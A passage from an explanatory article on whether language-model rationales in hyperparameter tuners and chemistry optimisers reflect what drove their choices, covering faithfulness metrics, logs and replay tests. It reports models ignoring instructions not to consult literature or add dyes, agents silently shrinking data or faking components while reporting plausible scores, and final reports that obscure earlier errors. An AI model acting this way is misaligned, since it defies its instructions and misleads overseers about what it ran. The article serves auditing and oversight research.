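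They also removed pieces of valid evidence. In one task, the user's current request allows two bags, but an old saved preference is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two when it saw both, four when the current request was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. The old preference had no visible effect until the current request was removed. This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. The tasks were built to contain conflicting evidence, so these rates are poor estimates for ordinary use.

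A tuner's prompt might contain a note from an old project recommending a learning rate of 0.01. Deleting the note may change nothing once the prompt also includes three trials with clear results. On the first turn, before any trials, the same note could determine the proposal. An engineer who tests one factor at a time, but only on the fourth turn, would conclude that the note is harmless, so the test is worth repeating at several points in the search.

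### Why there is no agreed measure

To validate a measure of faithfulness, researchers need to know what drove a decision, and nobody knows this for a language model's ordinary decisions. One solution is to construct cases where they do know what drove the decision.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures of faithfulness by giving models false beliefs. For example, one copy of a model believes that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both answer no, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. A good measure should score that explanation above "she is a lawyer" for the first copy, and random guessing would do so half the time.

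None of the seven measures tested beat a coin toss on all four tasks with both models. The results also varied widely. On the same fact-checking task, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28% for Gemma-2-9B. Measures that give only a yes or no did worst, with some scoring zero, partly because they often tie and the scoring counts a tie as a failure.

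The benchmark works only if the model adopts the false belief, and in one of the four tasks a check on this came out below 50%. Another weakness is that most of the explanations were written to fit the belief, not produced by the model. The results are a good reason to distrust any single measure, but they don't show that all seven are worthless.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to score better on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on the others improved too, as they should if all the measures track the same thing. Among four measures that involve altering the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions.

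Two of the measures seemed to conflict. The first scores reasoning as faithful if inserting a mistake into it makes the model less sure of its answer. The second scores reasoning as faithful if rewording it leaves the answer unchanged. Training on the first made results on the second worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts to every change in its reasoning does well on the first and badly on the second.

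Other studies have also found that results depend on how faithfulness is measured. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a measure based on removing the reasoning clearly separated two models, but ranked them in the opposite order from an independent criterion. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that even the definition of a "mention" greatly affects the results, and recommends that every study publish exactly how it classified mentions. In the tuning example, someone has to decide whether "given this ResNet's results so far" cites the network's name. If it does, the count of 1 in 20 could be much higher.

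### What to conclude when measures disagree

Suppose the engineer runs three tests on the invented tuner. Swapping the past scores changes 4 of 20 proposals. Replacing the recommendation in the rationale with a different one changes 18, and rewording the rationale without changing its meaning changes none. Together, these results show that the proposed values follow the written recommendation, which hardly depends on the scores. The results would contradict each other if all three were treated as measurements of "faithfulness".

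Averaging the three would hide that, so the engineer should rely on the test that matches the decision. The score swap helps in deciding whether to improve how the prompt presents the trials, and the replacement test helps someone who wants to correct a proposal by editing the rationale before the model writes the values.

A clear failure should also count for more than a pass. If renaming the network changes 14 proposals in 20 and only one rationale mentions the name, good results on other tests don't cancel that omission, because those tests measured something else. The engineer can act on the finding without settling how faithful the rationales are overall, because the table of measured effects shows which inputs change the proposals. Producing the table took 100 short calls to a language model, which will often cost less than training the network once.

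## What stored explanations can show after the run

The engineer in these examples can rerun the tuner at will. Someone who opens the log of a finished search months later has only what the loop stored. Whether the rationales in that log need to be faithful depends on what the reader wants to do with them:

| Purpose | Must the rationale be faithful? | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Check a claim about the network or the data | No | Trial results |
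| Collect ideas for the next search | No | New trials |
| Measure how well the tuner predicts results | No | The scores |
| Find out what the tuner ran | No, and no rationale can settle this | The executed code and settings |
| Find out why the tuner chose a value | Yes | Reruns with a changed prompt |
| Decide which part of the prompt to repair | Yes | Reruns with a changed prompt |

In the invented case, "more dropout lost 0.8" is worth keeping whatever produced the fourth proposal, because the next engineer can check it and use it. But the rationale alone can't support a handover note that the tuner lowered the learning rate because of trial 2, since that is a claim about what caused the choice.

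### What to keep

A record that serves all these purposes needs six things. For the fourth trial, they could look like this:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including the history | The goal, the ranges and the three rows, word for word | Running the decision again |
| Model version and sampling settings | The dated version, the temperature and the thinking setting | Running it on the same model |
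| Original rationale and when the model wrote it | The text, written before the values and before the trial | Telling it apart from a later account |
| Predicted result | A 70% chance of beating 84.0% | Scoring the prediction |
| Executed configuration | The values that reached the training script, with the code version | Checking that the trial tested the proposal |
| Score | 84.6%, from one training run | Comparing with the prediction |

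A history like LLMTuna's contains only configurations and scores. If the model can search the web or run code, the record must also include whatever those tools returned, since it was part of the model's input. If a statistical method proposes some of the trials, the record should label them.

### What 624 logs revealed

The largest public collection of such logs comes from Liverpool and was released with *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It covers 624 searches, run either by BORA, the team's hybrid of Bayesian optimisation and a language model, or by a language model alone. In the main task, the optimiser looked for the mix of ten ingredients that would make a light-driven catalyst produce hydrogen fastest. A statistical model fitted to 1,027 real experiments replaced the laboratory, so the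 researchers could repeat each search 10 or 20 times. A search usually consisted of 150 simulated experiments, and the best possible rate was 28.37 micromoles per hour.

Their software, Opsight, stored the same kind of hypotheses and rationales as the original BORA, along with the model's background research, regular summaries and a final report.

One search with Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a rate of only 9.25, compared with that model's average of 20.7. The log recorded that the model had repeatedly failed to put its first mixtures into the required format, so the software had filled the first 50 experiments with random ones. The model's written strategy was reasonable, and someone who read only that might have blamed bad luck or bad chemistry. In another poor run, a bug had kept the researchers' helpful advice from reaching the model. No rationale could have revealed that bug, because the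 model never saw the advice.

The logs were more informative when the model was given bad advice. Cissé and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a list of deliberately wrong hypotheses in 20 searches, including one that dyes would help. Nineteen searches recovered at least partly, and four of those found the best possible mixture. In another of the nineteen, which recovered unusually early, the model wrote after 60 experiments that dyes suppressed the rate, and the search finished at 27.94. In the one search that did not recover, the model never gave up on dyes, and its closing recommendations included a test of "more robust organic dyes". A plot in the supplement of the amount of one dye in every experiment confirms that the model kept adding it.

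In that run, the model's explanations match the mixtures it chose. This could be because the belief it stated led it to choose those mixtures, or because the bad advice in the prompt separately produced both the explanations and the mixtures.

In a third case, which concerns the amount of catalyst, some searches started with mostly good advice that included one slight error, a recommendation to use more than 4 mg when exactly 4 mg was best. In one of these searches, the language model first endorsed the high amount in its notes, then revised it about six minutes later in view of new data, and went on to find the best possible mixture. According to the record of who proposed each experiment, the statistical method was the first to leave the high range, in experiment 92. The language model may have needed that result to change its view, but nobody reran the search without experiment 92 to find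 out. Someone reading only the notes could conclude that the model reasoned its way out of the mistake.

### Words and actions

Some questions are better answered without reading the rationales. In 20 searches, Cissé and colleagues told GPT-5 not to consult the literature. It obeyed throughout in ten and consulted the literature anyway in the other ten. The two groups did about equally well, but this is a weak test of whether consulting the literature helps, because the model's own behavior determined which runs were in each group.

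In another test, the models were told not to add dyes. GPT-5 complied in all 20 of its runs, o3 in 2 of 10 and o4-mini in none of 10. The ingredients listed in each batch a model suggested show whether it complied. A tuner might similarly acknowledge a memory limit in its rationale but suggest a configuration that breaks it, so an engineer who wants to know whether the tuner respected the limit should read the configurations.

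The most instructive case combines both kinds of record. The researchers gave GPT-5 their own 2020 paper on this chemistry, the data from their laboratory experiments, both, or neither. Each row averages 20 searches:

| Attached to the prompt | Best rate after 25 experiments | Best rate after 150 | Salt in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 25.1 | 0.96 mL |
| 2020 paper | 18.5 | 21.8 | 0.34 mL |
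| Experimental data | 23.2 | 26.6 | 0.96 mL |
| Paper and data | 22.5 | 27.0 | 0.98 mL |

With the paper, the search started much better but finished worse. Looking for the reason, the researchers noticed that the model kept repeating in its notes that the paper's team had dropped salt because it helped a little, but less than other ingredients. Later experiments had shown that the best mixture contains 1 mL of salt.

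The notes suggested where to look, the doses confirmed that the model used less salt, and the comparison between prompts showed that attaching the paper caused the reduction. Together, these are much stronger evidence than any of the logs alone. Cissé and colleagues still describe their explanation as speculation, which seems right. Something in the paper other than the remarks about salt could have had the effect, and anyone who searches 40 long logs for the cause of a known result will probably find something plausible. Cissé and colleagues could test their explanation by attaching a copy of the paper without those remarks.

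### Checking the model against the flask

The group later moved to a real robot laboratory. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 choose mixtures from 25 ingredients. After 23 shared batches, the model and a team of chemists each continued separately for ten batches of 16. The chemists wrote down 26 hypotheses and spent about 35 person-hours on them.

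The laboratory then remade the best mixtures 15 times each. The chemists' mixture averaged 126 micromoles per hour, and those from two versions of the model's campaign averaged 117 and 103. The gap between 126 and 117 could be due to chance, and one team is too few to say much about chemists in general.

For anyone who relies on stored explanations, the study's error log matters more. The researchers compared the model's claims with the mixtures and the results, and found mismatches like these:

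- In batch 1, the model set out to compare four catalysts, but it also varied the other ingredients, so the comparison was not a fair one.
- After batch 15, it described the results around the best mixture as a "relatively flat optimum plateau". In fact, halving the amount of one surfactant had cut hydrogen production by almost half. The model took until batch 19 to notice.
- In batch 23, it repeated a mixture four times with an amount of ascorbic acid it had never used before, and gave no reason.
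- In batch 30, its mixtures contained 0.5 mL of platinum solution, although its rationale called for building on the best recent mixture, which had 1.25 mL.

The model's account of a plateau would have seemed sensible to a reader without the data. But a chemist could catch one serious error from the text alone, because the model had written out its calculation. It treated the whole mass of a platinum salt as platinum, when the metal makes up only about 40% of it.

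Yeow and colleagues attribute the platinum lapse in batch 30 to limits on how much text the model could process at once and to a failed data-analysis tool. Their explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by restoring the missing information and asking the model again.

The robot measured liquids almost perfectly, but 28% of its solid doses were off by at least 0.2 mg, a full step on the scale of permitted amounts. Those experiments tested different mixtures from the ones the model had proposed, so the laboratory stored the actual amounts and gave them to the model along with the intended ones. The hydrogen detector also saturated during the first 20 batches, which made the scores for the best mixtures too low. A tuner's log could similarly record settings that were never used if the training script silently rounded a batch size or capped a learning rate.

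### Tying each reason to a test

Most of these mismatches took hours of reading to find. Two recent systems store hypotheses in a form that makes such mismatches easier to find. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which gives every hypothesis a permanent identity, a testable prediction and a probability of being true. The model must attach evidence before changing the probability. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

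In one example, a hypothesis about crystal structures started with a score of 0.35, fell to 0.16 after the model attached a piece of evidence, and was finally marked as refuted. The log is append-only, and each entry carries a code computed from the previous entry, so a later edit would leave a trace.

The protocol fixes the order of events and prevents anyone from rewriting them unnoticed. It can't ensure that the evidence produced the change in belief, because the model both chooses the new probability and certifies its own evidence as sound. Across three research tasks, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the model may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough, and suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

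A tuner's scores are numbers, so a program can do more of the judging. In *FGSS-BO*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) add hypothesis records to LLAMBO, the form of Bayesian optimisation in which a language model predicts the scores. Each record contains a starting configuration called the anchor, a change to make to it, and the expected direction of the result. A program builds a matched test that makes only that change, where possible, and then updates a support score $q$:

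$$q_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} q + 0.12\,w & \text{if the result moved as expected} \\ q - 0.08\,w & \text{if it moved the other way} \end{cases}$$

The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the hypothesis is uncertain, the match is imperfect or earlier tests have already used the same anchor. In the invented case, the anchor could be trial 2, which has a learning rate of 0.003, dropout of 0.1 and an accuracy of 84.0%. The hypothesis is that a lower learning rate helps. If trial 4 changes only the learning rate and scores 84.6%, a support score of 0.60 rises to 0.72 with $w = 1$. If trial 4 had also changed dropout, it wouldn't count as a test of this hypothesis.

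Chen and colleagues point out that the support score isn't a probability. A success adds more than a failure removes, so a hypothesis that is right only 40% of the time would keep its score on average if every test had equal weight (0.4 × 0.12 = 0.6 × 0.08). The threshold for success is also low, at 2% of the range of scores seen so far. Here that is a gain of 0.06 points, and retraining the same network could easily produce a difference that large.

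It is also unclear whether the records improve the search. On a task about growing retinal cells, FGSS-BO's best result averaged 0.813, compared with 0.691 for a matched version of LLAMBO. A simpler version that only rewrote a prose summary after each round reached 0.785, and did slightly better than FGSS-BO when averaged over the whole search. Scrambling the feedback that went into the hypothesis records made no clear difference to either measure, much like shuffling the results in the gene searches. With six runs per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. On this evidence, such records are worth keeping because people can inspect them.

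### Scoring the predictions

If a rationale includes a prediction, anyone can measure its error after the run. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models make similar predictions. The researchers collected 288 ideas that language models had proposed for eight past machine-learning competitions. Five models read the existing code and its score, the idea, and the proposed code change, then predicted the new score. The researchers compared the predictions with the real results for 269 of the ideas.

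| Model | Right direction | R² | Predicted change per unit of real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

R² measures how closely predicted and real changes follow a straight line, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Every model underestimated large changes (last column). Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

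A tuner would probably predict outcomes less accurately than the table suggests. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that outcomes would vary, and some of those harmful changes must be easy to recognise. A tuner's proposals are all meant to improve the score, so it has to distinguish good ideas from ones that only look good.

When a tuner states its predictions as probabilities, the Brier score measures their accuracy:

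$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated chance that proposal $i$ will improve on the best result so far, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a log contains 20 proposals, each with a claimed 80% chance of improvement, and 6 of them improve. The score is

$$\frac{6 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 14 \times (0.8-0)^2}{20} = \frac{0.24 + 8.96}{20} = 0.46$$

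Always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. Anyone who took the tuner's confidence at face value would therefore have done better to ignore it. The 30% forecast relies on hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that 6 of 20 would improve. A fairer comparison would use the success rate from earlier searches.

The tuner in this example also gave every proposal the same probability, so a reader couldn't use the probabilities to decide which trials to run first. Suppose it had claimed 60% for ten proposals, of which six improved, and 10% for the other ten, none of which did. Its score would be 0.125, and an engineer with time for only ten trials could have skipped the ten that didn't improve.

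Opsight's logs give confidence as high, medium or low. Anyone could test those labels by counting how often the hypotheses at each level improved the best result.

These checks can show whether a claim is accurate, but not whether it influenced the choice. A tuner that picks every learning rate out of habit and then writes "80%" gets the same 0.46 as one that bases its choices on the forecast. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the stated reason was right. In one of the Liverpool searches, the model replaced a surfactant called SDS with another called PVP, expecting PVP to stabilise the mixture. Hydrogen production rose, but because PVP lowers it less than SDS does.

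### Accounts written too late

If a loop didn't store its rationales, a developer might ask a model to write them afterwards, and the results can look exactly like originals. Suppose trial 4 had scored 83.1%, below the best so far. A rationale written before the trial would have predicted an improvement. One written after the result might describe the trial as a check on whether 0.003 was already close to the optimum, which would hide the failed prediction. Withholding the score would keep the model from fitting its explanation to the result, but the new text would still be a guess about a past decision. A developer who adds such text to the log should label it as a reconstruction.

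Final reports carry a similar risk even when the same model wrote the original notes. In one poor search, GPT-5 wrongly concluded partway through that adding a base was harmful, and planned its next mixtures without any. Cissé and colleagues think this mistake prevented the search from reaching a good result. The final report's first recommendation, under the heading "Reproducibility and mapping near the optimum", was to explore mixtures with plenty of base. The advice is good, but it reads like the next step in an orderly search and does not indicate that the model had earlier ruled out base.

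A report can also be hard to match to the run. In the search that recovered unusually early from bad advice, the final report dates the near-elimination of dyes to "iteration 3", but according to Cissé and colleagues, the model was emphasising dyes through batch 5. The report's numbering may start from a different point. A reader can resolve the discrepancy by looking up the dye doses, if someone kept them.

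### Code that does something else

Tuners that edit code can also run something different from what they record. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that reproduce published machine-learning experiments in *Beyond Execution*. When an experiment was too slow or kept failing, agents sometimes cut the data or the training time without reporting it, or replaced a component meant to learn with a lookup of the answers. The code still ran and produced believable scores.

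For example, a tuner might propose a wider network, run out of memory, and shrink its images from 256 to 64 pixels on each side. The log would then contain a rationale about width and a score that also reflected the lower resolution. Even if the rationale were a faithful account of the proposal, the engineer would still draw the wrong lesson about width.

Yu and colleagues deal with this by listing in advance the components, data and measures the experiment must use, then checking the finished code against the list. A tuner's developer could do something similar by storing the code changes made in each trial.

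Departures like these may be uncommon when the proposal is precise. Bansal and colleagues had two models each write code for the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result with either model's code. Most of the rest were open-ended ideas or failed implementations. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped training early and submitted a trivial prediction.

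### Running an old decision again

If the log contains the exact prompt, an engineer can rerun a stored decision with one input changed, such as swapped scores or a removed default, long after the search has ended. This is called counterfactual replay, and it lets the engineer test the stored rationale.

Yeow and colleagues built their software to save the state of the search after every batch, so that a copy can restart from any saved point. They asked GPT-5.1 for its first batch 20 times with ten background files attached and 20 times without them. They also restarted the search 20 times from the end of batch 23. The last column gives the average distance between the batches that different restarts proposed, so a smaller number means the restarts agreed more closely.

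| Information available | Restarts that proposed SDS | Distance between restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 4 of 20 | 0.28 |
| Task description and files | 14 of 20 | 0.18 |
| Files and 23 batches of history | 20 of 20 | 0.07 |

The files made the model much more likely to try SDS, which turned out to be part of the best mixtures. The logs show that, with the files, the model always relied on a key paper about these catalysts and argued for SDS from the measurements supplied. Without the files, it found that paper in only a quarter of the restarts, and in half of the restarts it found a different paper reporting that SDS was harmful. So the literature the model cited probably influenced its choice. But the test removed all ten files at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

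The history narrowed the proposals even more, but it contained both the measured results and the model's own earlier hypotheses. To separate their effects, the researchers would have to restart the model with the results and no hypotheses, or with the same hypotheses and altered results.

Replay has practical limits because providers retire old models and a web search may return different pages a year later. The record therefore needs the text that the tools returned and the model version, since a replay that uses a newer model tests that model rather than the original.

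Replays also cannot establish whether a single decision depended on a particular trial, however many are run, but they can put a lower bound on the probability that it did. Suppose the stored prompt for the fourth turn leads to a learning rate of 0.001 in 40 of 50 replays, but in only 12 of 50 when the engineer removes trial 2. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 28 of the 40 proposals depended on trial 2. If the original proposal was typical of those 40, there is at least a 70% chance that it did too. The engineer can write that in the handover note, which is more than the rationale could have justified.
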